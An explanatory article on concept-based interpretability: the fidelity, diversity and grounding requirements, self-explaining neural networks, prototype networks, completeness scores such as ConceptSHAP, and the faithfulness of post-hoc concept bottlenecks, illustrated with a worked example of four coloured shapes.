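# What makes a learned concept interpretable: fidelity, diversity and grounding

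## Concepts as units of explanation and the three requirements

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a model's predictions using properties a person might recognise, such as stripes, wheels or a forked tail. Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants are fitted to examples during training. Such a network receives a photograph as many thousands of pixel values, and a list of the pixels that most influenced the answer "zebra" may be accurate but of little use to anyone. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) argue in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that pixels are the wrong level of abstraction for an explanation, because people group similar things together and reason with the groups.

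In this literature, a concept is a variable computed from an input and offered to a person as a unit of explanation. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between indicate the degree to which it is present. The concept encoder, written h, turns an input x into k such values, h₁(x) to hₖ(x). When the concepts are learned, training determines what each hᵢ computes, with no guarantee that it corresponds to anything people have a name for. The field uses its terms loosely. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks tend to speak of "features", and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects called features, from single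 neurons to parts of circuits, each with its own assumptions about what makes a unit interpretable.

An engineer can build concepts into a network, so that it first computes the k concept values and then computes its prediction from them. Alternatively, an engineer can take a finished network, record the numbers that arise in one of its inner layers (its activations), and fit another function that computes concepts from them. Yeh and colleagues point out that building concepts in doesn't help with the many models that already exist. Extraction works on those models, but the scores for how much each extracted concept contributed describe a reconstructed model, in which the concepts replace the activations. Kůr and colleagues note that the reconstructed model's predictions may differ from those of the original.

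A person may specify the concepts with labelled examples, such as "striped" and "not striped", or the training procedure may find them without labels. It is hardest to say what makes a concept interpretable when there are no labels, because nobody has specified what h₃ is supposed to mean.

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) called the learning of interpretable concepts ill-defined and proposed three minimal requirements. Fidelity requires that the concepts describing an input preserve its relevant information. Diversity requires that a few non-overlapping concepts be enough to describe the input. Grounding requires that each concept have a meaning a person can understand immediately. Later papers have proposed other lists, but none has gained consensus. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised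 Concept-Based Models* (2025) requires that concepts capture the input, support the task and correspond to human constructs. In effect, this splits fidelity into two requirements, omits diversity and renames grounding "alignment". The paper treats alignment as the major challenge when labels are missing.

### Fidelity and diversity as quantities

Information theory defines "preserving information" exactly. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, two independent tosses have 2, and a toss of a coin with heads on both sides has 0. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values. Mutual information, I(Z;X) = H(X) − H(X|Z), is the average amount by which learning Z reduces the uncertainty about X.

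I(Z;Y) measures task fidelity, which is how relevant the concepts are to the label Y that the model has to predict. I(Z;X) measures instance fidelity, which is how relevant they are to the individual input X. Concepts that determine the input completely also keep all of its information about the label, but concepts can keep all of that information without determining the input. For example, the single concept "is a zebra" would have perfect task fidelity for a zebra detector, but it would erase the rest of the photograph and explain nothing.

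It is not clear that both quantities should be as high as possible. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, argue for keeping I(Z;Y) high so that the explanation is true to its target, but say that a lower I(Z;X) makes it simpler and more widely applicable. One of their experiments also shows that these quantities track an explanation's quality only loosely. They trained a decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists had written a sample of the medieval Avila Bible from ten measurements of the writing. They then explained one of its predictions with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. Overwriting three measurements at random left the estimate of I(Z;Y) at 0.51, against 0.49 for the untouched data, yet the explanation was wrong because the tree depended on one of the overwritten measurements. Sorting the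 measurements into coarse ranges lowered the estimate to 0.41, but the explanation agreed better with the tree's real rules. This example covers only one prediction by one tree. Also, since processing the data cannot add information about the label, the rise from 0.49 to 0.51 must be estimation error, so differences of that size deserve little weight.

In real networks, I(Z;X) is typically infinite when inputs and concepts take continuous values and h is deterministic, so practitioners usually measure the reconstruction error of an autoencoder instead. An encoder turns the input into a code, a decoder reconstructs the input from the code, and training reduces the difference between the input and its reconstruction. A small reconstruction error is evidence that the code has kept most of the input. Kůr and colleagues apply an autoencoder to a model's activations. They prove that the resulting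 error in the model's output is at most a constant times the reconstruction error, provided there is a limit to how strongly the last part of the model can amplify a small change.

Diversity requires concepts to be few and not to overlap, and a set can have either property without the other. Two copies of "striped" are few but overlap entirely. Ten thousand independent details of a photograph do not overlap, but they are far too many. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) has a separate term for each requirement in its training objective, "conciseness" and "diversity". "Few" may limit either the total number of concepts or only the number active for any one input. Statistical independence, I(Zᵢ;Zⱼ) = 0 for every pair, is the cleanest definition of not overlapping, but it is rather strict. "Has feathers" and "has a beak" occur together in most photographs of birds and so share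 a good deal of information, though their meanings are clearly different. *DISSECT* (2021), a method that explains an image classifier by generating a series of altered images for each concept, comes closer to measuring difference in meaning. It scores concepts by whether another classifier can tell, from an original and an altered image, which concept produced the alteration.

Both requirements can be written as formulas once someone chooses a label, a distribution of inputs, a decoder and a definition of overlap. Reasonable people will choose differently, but each set of choices gives a number for each requirement.

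### Fidelity is not faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend. They also complain that the terms are not standardised. Some authors use "fidelity" for how well an explanation reproduces the model's decisions, as Kůr and colleagues do with their "fidelity error". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola apply "fidelity" to the information in the concepts and "faithfulness" to the relevance scores that come with them.

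In *Use and usability*, a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. A state can meet the first three conditions and still have no effect on behaviour. Fidelity concerns information and usefulness, while faithfulness concerns use. For example, if a network's concepts include colour but it ignores colour when naming a shape, its fidelity is unaffected, but an explanation that gave colour as a reason for its answer would be false.

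Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that concepts built into a model are faithful, because a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be verified. Verification is difficult because nobody has direct access to a model's reasoning to compare the explanation with. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers therefore use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

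### Two descriptions of the same four pictures

Suppose a model receives only four pictures, each equally often: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Let S be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle, and let C be 1 for red and 0 for blue. S and C are then independent fair bits, and the picture has an entropy of 2 bits. The label Y is the shape, so Y = S. Representation A consists of the concepts S and C. Representation B consists of the concepts (S xor C) and C, where "xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

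| Picture | A = (S, C) | B = (S xor C, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Each picture has a unique code under both A and B, so the code identifies the picture, and H(X|Z) = 0 and I(Z;X) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The code also determines the label, S, which can be read directly under A and computed as (S xor C) xor C under B, so I(Z;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit in both cases. Both representations have two concepts. The concepts of B are independent, since S xor C equals 1 for half of the red pictures and half of the blue ones. The codes (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) each occur a quarter of the time under both A and B, so any diversity measure that depends only on the distribution of concept values gives the two representations the same score.

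But the first concept of B is 1 for blue squares and red circles and 0 for red squares and blue circles, and English has no ordinary word for that grouping. A and B have the same fidelity and diversity but differ in grounding, so grounding does not follow from the other two requirements.

One could object that B stores the label in an awkward form, but whether A or B has this problem depends on the label. Under A, the concept S alone carries the whole bit about the label. Under B, neither concept carries any of it without the other. (Yeh and colleagues give a larger case, a model that outputs the xor of many fair bits, where leaving out any one bit reduces prediction to guessing.) Baker and colleagues would call this a difference of format, and a rule that the prediction must be a thresholded weighted sum of the concepts would admit A and exclude B. If the label were S xor C, however, the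 same rule would admit B and exclude A. If the label were colour, it would admit both, including the nameless concept.

Calling S simple and S xor C a compound doesn't help much either, because someone who started from the concepts of B would have to define S as the xor of the two. Measuring simplicity from the pixels would presumably make a detector for shape alone simpler than one for a combination of shape and colour, but it would make the brightness of a single pixel simpler still, and concepts were meant to replace pixels.

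Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, argues that information theory can characterise which information a representation preserves but largely does not describe how the representation is organised internally. Shani also uses "grounding" in an older sense, due to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, for the connection between a concept and something outside the conceptual system, such as perception. In that sense S xor C is well grounded, because anyone can check its value by looking at a picture, but it lacks a connection to the concepts that people already have. The difficulty also arises outside toy cases. *Interpretability and Explainability*, a review by Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), cites a theorem showing that separate, meaningful factors cannot be learned from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions.

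### What a definition of grounding could look like

Grounding could be defined by a criterion that a computer can evaluate from the model and the data alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) comes close with its working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition deliberately allows features that people might not understand, which suits the study of networks but makes it unsuitable as a definition of grounding. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) instead constrains the form of a concept. Its method extracts each concept from the input text as a sequence of words, which the paper takes to ensure grounding. People can read the words, but this constraint does not ensure that the sequences extracted for one concept in different texts share a subject.

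A criterion can also refer to a specified person, so that a machine concept passes only if it matches an entry in that person's vocabulary. For most English speakers, S would pass and S xor C would fail, but S xor C would also pass for players of a card game in which blue squares and red circles form a suit. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, following the computer scientist Tim Miller, hold that the perceived quality of an explanation depends on the background of whoever gives it and whoever receives it. This kind of criterion reflects that dependence, but it rests on the strong assumption that somebody can write down the person's concepts in a form that a computer can compare with its own.

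The remaining option is to test behaviour. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, a software library for explaining language models, state that users who can predict the concept values from the input, and the output from the concept values, can simulate the model and in that sense understand it. Yeh and colleagues report a related experiment in which 50 people judged whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. When shown maps of important pixels, 52% of them answered correctly, barely better than chance, but they were almost always right when shown scores for human-defined concepts.

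People can do well on such a test without understanding the concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is not. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and would perform better, even though every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg are criticizing the use of human performance as evidence of faithfulness, but the same problem applies to grounding.

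Behavioural tests and vocabulary tests can also disagree. Ordinary vocabulary has no word for S xor C, but "blue square or red circle" is an easy rule, and after a minute's practice a person could probably give the concept's value for every picture without a mistake. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked for an immediate interpretation but did not say how much practice a person could have first.

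## The self-explaining network that stated the three requirements

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first stated fidelity, diversity and grounding as requirements on one component of their self-explaining neural network. To build the network, they started from linear regression and relaxed it step by step, adding constraints meant to preserve what makes linear regression easy to interpret.

### From linear regression to concepts

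Linear regression predicts a number with the formula f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ. People can interpret it because the inputs xᵢ are measurements with known meanings, each coefficient θᵢ gives the direction and strength of one input's effect, and the model adds the contributions θᵢxᵢ, so a reader can consider each one separately.

The first relaxation lets the coefficients depend on the input, so that f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)xᵢ (leaving out the constant), with a neural network computing θ(x). This form alone hardly restricts the model. Setting θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁ and all the other coefficients to 0 reproduces an arbitrary function F wherever x₁ is not zero. The explanation would then attribute every prediction to x₁, whatever F depends on. The coefficients therefore have to change slowly, so that the model behaves like a linear one around each input.

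The next relaxation replaces the raw inputs with concepts, which gives f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x). The explanation of a prediction is the list of k concept values hᵢ(x) with their relevance scores θᵢ(x). In classification, each concept has a separate score for each class.

The formal definition also allows a more general function g in place of the sum. It requires g to keep the contributions separate and never decrease when one of them increases, θ to be stable relative to h, k to be small, and hᵢ(x) to be "an interpretable representation of x". The conditions on g and θ are mathematical, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave the choice and number of concepts to the application, so whether a model counts as self-explaining depends on a judgement that the definition doesn't describe.

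Stability means that around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood and a constant L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for every x in the neighbourhood. The coefficients can therefore change quickly only where the concept values do too. A model can meet this and every other mathematical condition in the definition while relying on a concept without a name, such as D in representation B of the four coloured shapes (D = S xor C, together with C). With fixed coefficients, B could not give the shape S. With input-dependent coefficients, S = (1 − 2C)·D + C is correct for all four pictures. The coefficient of D is 1 for blue pictures and −1 for red ones, and the inequality holds with L = 2 for every pair of pictures.

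### The training loss

A penalty enforces stability during training. If the coefficients were constants, the gradient of f (its rates of change with respect to the inputs) would be Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ(x). The penalty is the distance between the actual gradient and this one:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x)‖

When g is a sum, the product rule gives Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x) for the difference inside the bars, which is the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the coefficients. For example, a model with one input, h(x) = x and θ(x) = x has f(x) = x². At x = 3 the prediction changes at a rate of 6, but the coefficient is only 3, so it understates the concept's influence by half. The penalty is 3, whereas it would be 0 if the coefficient were constant. In models with several concepts, the penalty is only a proxy for stability, because the terms of the sum can cancel while individual coefficients change quickly.

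The full training loss is L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h, where L_y measures classification errors, L_h is a loss on the concepts, and λ and ξ weight the penalties.

For fidelity, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained h as the encoder of an autoencoder, so L_h penalises differences between the input and its reconstruction. They ask only that the concepts preserve "relevant information", but this loss pushes the concepts to preserve everything, including the slant of a handwritten digit and the thickness of the pen, so it targets instance fidelity. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post about an extension of the model, makes this objection and proposes using two autoencoders. The first receives the label and learns the remaining variation, or "style". The second receives the style and learns the concepts, so training puts less pressure on the concepts to encode style.

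The classification loss doesn't guarantee task fidelity either, because θ(x) also depends on the whole input. If every concept always equalled 1, f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) would be an ordinary neural network and could be very accurate. The reconstruction and stability penalties discourage this extreme case. Still, the network's accuracy doesn't show how well the concepts alone would predict the label, which completeness scores measure. This matters here because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola relied mainly on θ for modelling power.

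They used sparsity to encourage diversity, meaning that only a few concepts are active for any one input. The loss printed in the paper has no separate sparsity term, although the appendix calls ξ the sparsity strength. Sparsity does not prevent concepts from overlapping, which is also a problem with sparse autoencoders.

The loss has no term for grounding. After training, the method displays the few training examples with the highest value of hᵢ as the meaning of concept i. The paper calls grounding "more subjective" and leaves two alternatives to future work: generating artificial inputs that activate one concept and no others, and displaying the encoder's learned filters. All three methods present a concept that training has already fixed, so they can't change what it computes, even if nobody has a word for it.

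### What the experiments measured

The network whose explanations appear in the paper classified 99.03% of test images correctly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting, a drop of only about 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 78.56%, on a par with regularised models of that size according to the paper. On COMPAS, where the task was to predict the reoffending risk scores that a company's software had given to defendants, the network achieved 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. However, the COMPAS network used the raw inputs as its concepts, so the comparison is evidence for input-dependent coefficients but not for learned concepts.

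Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured faithfulness by setting one coefficient at a time to zero and correlating the resulting drop in the predicted class's probability with the relevance scores. Some agreement is built into the architecture, because removing concept i from an additive model changes the class score by exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x). They measured stability by searching near each input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the concepts. The self-explaining network was consistently and substantially more stable than the other explanation methods. The comparison seems fair to those methods, since the search could use gradients against the self-explaining network but had only 40 or 200 trials against the others.

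The paper reports no such measurement for intelligibility, but shows examples and describes them. One MNIST concept "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes", mostly in sevens, while another consists largely of stylised twos. In CIFAR10 the concepts correspond to dominant colours and patterns, such as stripes. The relevance scores also help explain why the network mistook a CIFAR10 deer for a ship, as they suggest that the blue background caused the error.

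Four graduate students later re-implemented the network, and one of them described the results in a blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They obtained similar accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS, but the stability penalty reduced accuracy considerably more than the original paper had reported. They also struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense, and the ones they found were not representative. The post warns against concluding that the original results are invalid, since many factors influence such an experiment. The students' judgement of what makes sense was also as informal as the original one. But if sensible explanations are rare, a few selected examples are poor evidence of grounding.

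### What a handful of images can convey

The same post contains a small, accidental test of grounding by example. The original paper associates one MNIST concept with diagonal strokes, while the post describes what appears to be the same concept as a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke. Both descriptions fit a set of sevens, but only the paper's description fits a plain slash.

This ambiguity is inherent in the method. Suppose that inputs come in N kinds, that a concept is either active or inactive for each kind, and that the display shows l kinds for which it is active. Then 2^(N−l) different concepts fit the display. With ten kinds and three on display, there are 128. People choose a description that comes readily to mind rather than considering all 128, and the method succeeds only if their choice matches the network's concept. The method therefore relies on the viewer and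 the network generalising from examples in the same way.

The students object that showing the inputs with the highest activations is arbitrary, since showing those with the lowest would suggest a different interpretation of the same concept. They instead replaced the autoencoder with one that encourages independent concepts, varied one concept at a time, and displayed the reconstructed images as a series. A series shows more of a concept's range than a set of extremes does. In their example, though, one series shows a blob opening into a seven and then turning into a diagonal stroke, which is hardly easier to name. Two of the concepts also still overlapped.

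### Prototypes and similarity

Prototype networks use the examples they display in their calculations, whereas a self-explaining network's examples only illustrate its calculations. In ProtoPNet, a bird classifier from 2019, each prototype is the internal representation of a patch from a training photograph. The network compares patches of a new photograph with its prototypes and classifies the bird from the similarity scores.

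Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that prototype explanations are interpretable only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. If the network's ratings are based on different features from the person's, the person would have to understand the network's internal representations, which the prototypes were supposed to make unnecessary.

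They tested both directions. To find patches that the network rates as similar but people do not, they added noise too faint for people to notice. A prototype of a bird's head then matched a bird's stomach. All of the altered photographs in this demonstration were still classified correctly, so the prediction would not have alerted a user. In a sample of 200 photographs, noise could shift at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary place in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93% for another. Training the networks to resist such noise lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 76% to 56% for the first network and from 80% to 59% for the second.

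To test the other direction, they compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEGs. The trained networks gave high similarity scores to compressed test photographs and much lower scores to the originals, which look almost the same to people. One network was 80% accurate on a test set with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% accurate on the original test set. It had learned to use the compression artefacts, and nothing in the prototypes showed this.

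The noise experiment required a deliberate attack, and neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such attacks. The JPEG experiment is more worrying because data from several sources could easily contain such a pattern by accident. Compressing randomly chosen training images largely restored the accuracy and made the similarity scores less erratic, but somebody has to suspect the problem before they can apply this fix. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They point out that anyone can see when a network confuses a head with a stomach, while a similar error in a medical image might go unnoticed.

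### Later self-explaining networks

The architecture has since spread to other fields. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) applies it to mobile networks, and *CoxSE* (2026) applies it to survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as death. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) rates its interpretability three out of five, partly because understanding the learned concepts may still require domain knowledge.

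Researchers have designed several image classifiers to improve the concepts themselves, often changing what the requirements mean. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) aims for concepts that stay the same across different kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches. Its "concept grounding" pulls a class's concept values in both kinds of image towards a shared average, or prototype. Its "fidelity" is the overlap between the concepts of two inputs from the same class, which rose on MNIST from 0.81 for the original network to 0.94. Neither quantity involves a person, and a set of concepts that each detected one class would have perfect overlap while explaining nothing beyond the label. The networks could have learned such a set, since they had as many concepts as classes.

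*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) treats class detectors as a failure of grounding. It returns to fixed coefficients. Each concept counts for a class, against it or not at all, always with the same weight, and a class uses on average 5 of 50 concepts. The input can affect the prediction only through the concepts, so accuracy is a reasonable measure of the concepts' task fidelity. On a dataset of 200 bird species, accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 86.7% for an ordinary network. The diversity score depends on whether the five most important concepts respond to different places in the image. It rose from 51.6% to 78.1%, though the colour and the shape of a beak would overlap by this measure.

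Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn used two scores for grounding. Alignment is based on human annotations of attributes such as wing colour. For each concept, it measures how much the activation rises, relative to its average, when the attribute that raises it most is present. Dependence is the share of a decision that comes from the single most important concept, and a high value suggests that the concept is a class detector. Q-SENN had an alignment of 2.2 and a dependence of 30%. Without the restriction to equal weights, alignment improved to 3.1 but dependence worsened to 46.8%. Each version is therefore better grounded on one score, and the original requirement offers no way to choose between them. The researchers acknowledge that measuring interpretability for humans would require experiments with people.

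A successor, *QPM* (2025), chooses the concepts and assigns exactly five to each class by solving an optimisation problem. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) added a "Feature Grounding Loss", which rewards activation of the concepts assigned to the correct class and penalises activation of the rest. Alignment on the bird dataset rose from 3.0 to 3.8 with no loss of accuracy. The new loss uses only class labels, and a standard sparsity penalty raised alignment to 3.4, half of the gain. The human attributes are used only afterwards, to score the concepts.

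Most datasets have no such annotations. For these, Q-SENN proposes naming concepts with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Q-SENN tests this on the bird dataset, which has annotations, by ranking all 312 attributes on how well they fit each concept. The attribute CLIP chose first ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 157th for a random choice.

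## Completeness scores: do the concepts keep the information that matters?

A self-explaining network can be accurate without having task fidelity. Measuring task fidelity requires blocking every route from the input to the prediction that bypasses the concepts, then checking how much accuracy remains. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to define a completeness score for concepts extracted from a trained network.

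### The score

Split the network at one of its inner layers. The lower layers turn an input x into activations, and the upper layers, written u here, turn the activations into the model's prediction f(x). The concept encoder h computes concept values from the activations. A map g then converts the concept values back into activations, from which u computes a prediction. If y is the correct label and r is the accuracy of random guessing, then

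completeness = (max over g of P[u(g(h(x))) = y] − r) / (P[f(x) = y] − r)

The numerator is the best accuracy any g can reach from the concept values alone, minus chance accuracy. The denominator is the model's own accuracy minus chance accuracy. For example, Yeh and colleagues extracted four concepts from a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 0.9 accuracy, and reported a completeness of 0.97. Chance accuracy is 0.5, so the concepts alone allowed an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.89.

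Nobody can search through all possible maps, so they trained g as a small neural network with 500 hidden units. They kept u fixed, which takes less computation than training a new network from concepts to labels and makes the score depend on the model under study. The 2022 chapter by Yeh and colleagues also describes a variant that leaves out the model and measures how well the concepts predict a dataset's labels.

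In statistics, a summary of some data is sufficient for a quantity if the rest of the data adds no information about that quantity once you know the summary. The completeness score is based on the assumption that good concepts are a sufficient statistic for the model's output. Two inputs with the same concept values should then receive the same prediction, and some function g can recover that prediction from the concept values.

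Accuracy is a weaker test than sufficiency. Suppose the model and the concept-based prediction are each right for 90% of inputs. Completeness is then 1, but if they err on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of all inputs. The score can exceed 1 if g corrects some of the model's errors.

### The choice of map

In the example of the four coloured shapes, the label is the shape S, and representation B consists of the colour C and D = S xor C. Suppose the model always names the shape correctly, so the denominator of the completeness score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If g can be any function, it can compute D xor C, which equals S, so the completeness of B is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1.

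Now suppose that the prediction must be a thresholded weighted sum of the concept values. The best such rule gets three of the four pictures right. For example, answering "square" whenever D + C is at least 1 is wrong only for the red circle. The best accuracy is therefore 0.75, and completeness is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. Representation A scores 1 under either kind of rule.

Both scores for B are correct, so a completeness score means little unless it is reported with the set of allowed maps. Yeh and colleagues allow g to be linear or a neural network. If any map is allowed, completeness is related to the mutual information I(Z;Y), because both then depend only on how often each combination of concept values and label occurs.

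For a single concept with two values, the best accuracy has a closed form. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, code the concept c and the model's prediction f as −1 or +1, and use the model's predictions in place of the correct labels. They prove that the best accuracy is

½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ), summed over ℓ = −1 and ℓ = +1

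The function g depends only on the value of c, so the best rule is to give the model's more common answer among the inputs with that value. If the model answers +1 for a fraction p of those inputs, this rule is right with probability max(p, 1 − p) = ½ + ½|2p − 1|, where 2p − 1 is the average of f over them. Subtracting a chance level of ½ and dividing by ½ gives a completeness equal to the sum.

The model answers "square" for half of the pictures with D = 1 and half of those with D = 0. Both averages are 0, so D alone has a completeness of 0. C alone also has a completeness of 0, although the pair has a completeness of 1 if g is unrestricted.

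The baseline is also too low when some labels are much more common than others. Suppose a model answers "zebra" for 5% of photographs, and a concept is unrelated to its answers. The average of f is then 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 whether or not the concept is present, which gives a completeness of 0.9. The useless concept scores well because always answering "not a zebra" agrees with the model 95% of the time. In such cases, the chance level should be the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

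### Discovering concepts and dividing the credit

Yeh and colleagues also used completeness as a training objective. In their method, a concept is a direction in the space of activations. Its value for a patch of an image is the dot product of the patch's activations with that direction, or 0 if the product is below a threshold. Training adjusts the directions and g together to increase the probability that u assigns to the correct label. The method keeps a separate value for every patch. With the 49 overlapping patches of one common network, g receives 245 numbers from five concepts, which is much more information than a reader gets from the five concepts' names.

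Two further terms shape the concepts. One encourages diversity by penalising directions that are similar to each other. Concepts still overlapped in an experiment on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, where the researchers removed 17 near-duplicates from the 70 concepts they had trained. The other term rewards closeness between each concept and its nearest training patches. The researchers intended this to make concepts coherent and easier to interpret, but closeness is measured in the network's activations, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this can be very different from similarity as people judge it.

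To divide a completeness score η among m concepts, Yeh and colleagues adapted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a group's earnings. They call the result ConceptSHAP. The share of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m!] · [η(T ∪ {i}) − η(T)]

where the sum runs over every set T of the other concepts. This is equivalent to adding the concepts one at a time in random order and averaging the rise in completeness when concept i joins. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts receive equal shares, a concept that never changes the score receives nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two scores are the weighted sums of the separate shares.

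With an unrestricted g, D and C receive half each, because whichever is added first leaves completeness at 0 and the other raises it to 1. Two identical copies of the concept S also receive half each, because the first copy added raises completeness to 1 and the other adds nothing. Equal shares can therefore mean either that the two concepts are useful only together or that one of them is redundant.

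### A test with known concepts

To check whether their method finds the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues generated images from 15 kinds of shape. Each kind was present with probability ½, in a random colour and position. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, all logical functions of the same five shapes, so the other ten shapes were irrelevant. For example, one label was whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present.

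Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning then judged the concepts. For each concept, they looked at the ten closest image patches and chose the most common and coherent shape from the list of 15. Every student judged two randomly chosen methods, so eight students judged each method. The alternatives were k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and two versions of ACE, which clusters pieces of images by their activations.

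| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 | Answers matching the most common answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness-based method | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE, on patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE, on image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

The students largely agreed on what the ACE concepts showed, but identified only about three of the five relevant shapes from them. ACE had found some shapes more than once. People can evidently agree on the name of every concept in a set that omits much of what the model needs, so grounding does not guarantee fidelity.

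An automatic measure of how accurately the best-matching concepts could detect the five shapes gave a similar ranking. The completeness-based method scored 0.98, and the others scored 0.74 to 0.88. However, naming was easy in this study because the images contained only the 15 listed shapes and the students just had to pick one.

The film reviews had no such list. Two of the four concepts responded to phrases of criticism and one to strong praise, but the fourth is harder to name. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it concerns the plot, and its closest phrases include one about waiting for *Return of the Jedi*. When they appended five phrases from the most negative concept to the test reviews, the average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Five phrases from the most positive concept raised it to 0.678. This shows that the phrases affect the model, but any competent classifier would presumably respond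 to "worst" and "excellent", whatever concepts it used.

### Scrambled concepts

Completeness alone did not make the concepts in the synthetic images nameable. Let φ be an invertible function of the concept values, meaning that it maps different codes to different codes. If g recovers the prediction from h(x), then undoing φ and applying g recovers it from φ(h(x)) with the same accuracy. Any invertible scrambling of a complete set is therefore also complete when g is unrestricted. Representation B is such a scrambling of A.

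Restricting the prediction to a thresholded weighted sum rules out B but not every scrambling. The concepts S + C and S − C also pass because half their sum is S, even though S + C has the same value for blue squares and red circles.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrate the problem in full-sized networks. They study models built by adding a layer of named concepts to a finished network and training a new classifier on the concept values. If the network's activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a linear map can almost certainly recover them from m random weighted sums. A classifier can therefore work from random concepts. On a collection of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the original network. Models with real concept names did only marginally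 better than models with the same number of random concepts.

They then replaced the trained classifier with the correct rule for deriving the class from the true concepts. Each test image showed one object with a known shape, colour and texture. One model had learned its concepts from images that looked very different from the test images, and its accuracy fell from 100% with the trained classifier to 21% with the correct rule. Another had taken its concept labels from an object detector, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 4%, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing. The trained classifiers had compensated for concepts that did not match their names. Fixing the rule in advance exposes this mismatch, but it cannot be done for concepts learned without labels.

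Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, instead remove the trained map. They argue that the map represents the calculation a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction, so a complicated map only moves the difficulty into that calculation. Their measure, SURF, scores each class by multiplying each concept value by its stated importance for that class and adding the results. It then compares the scores for all classes with the model's own.

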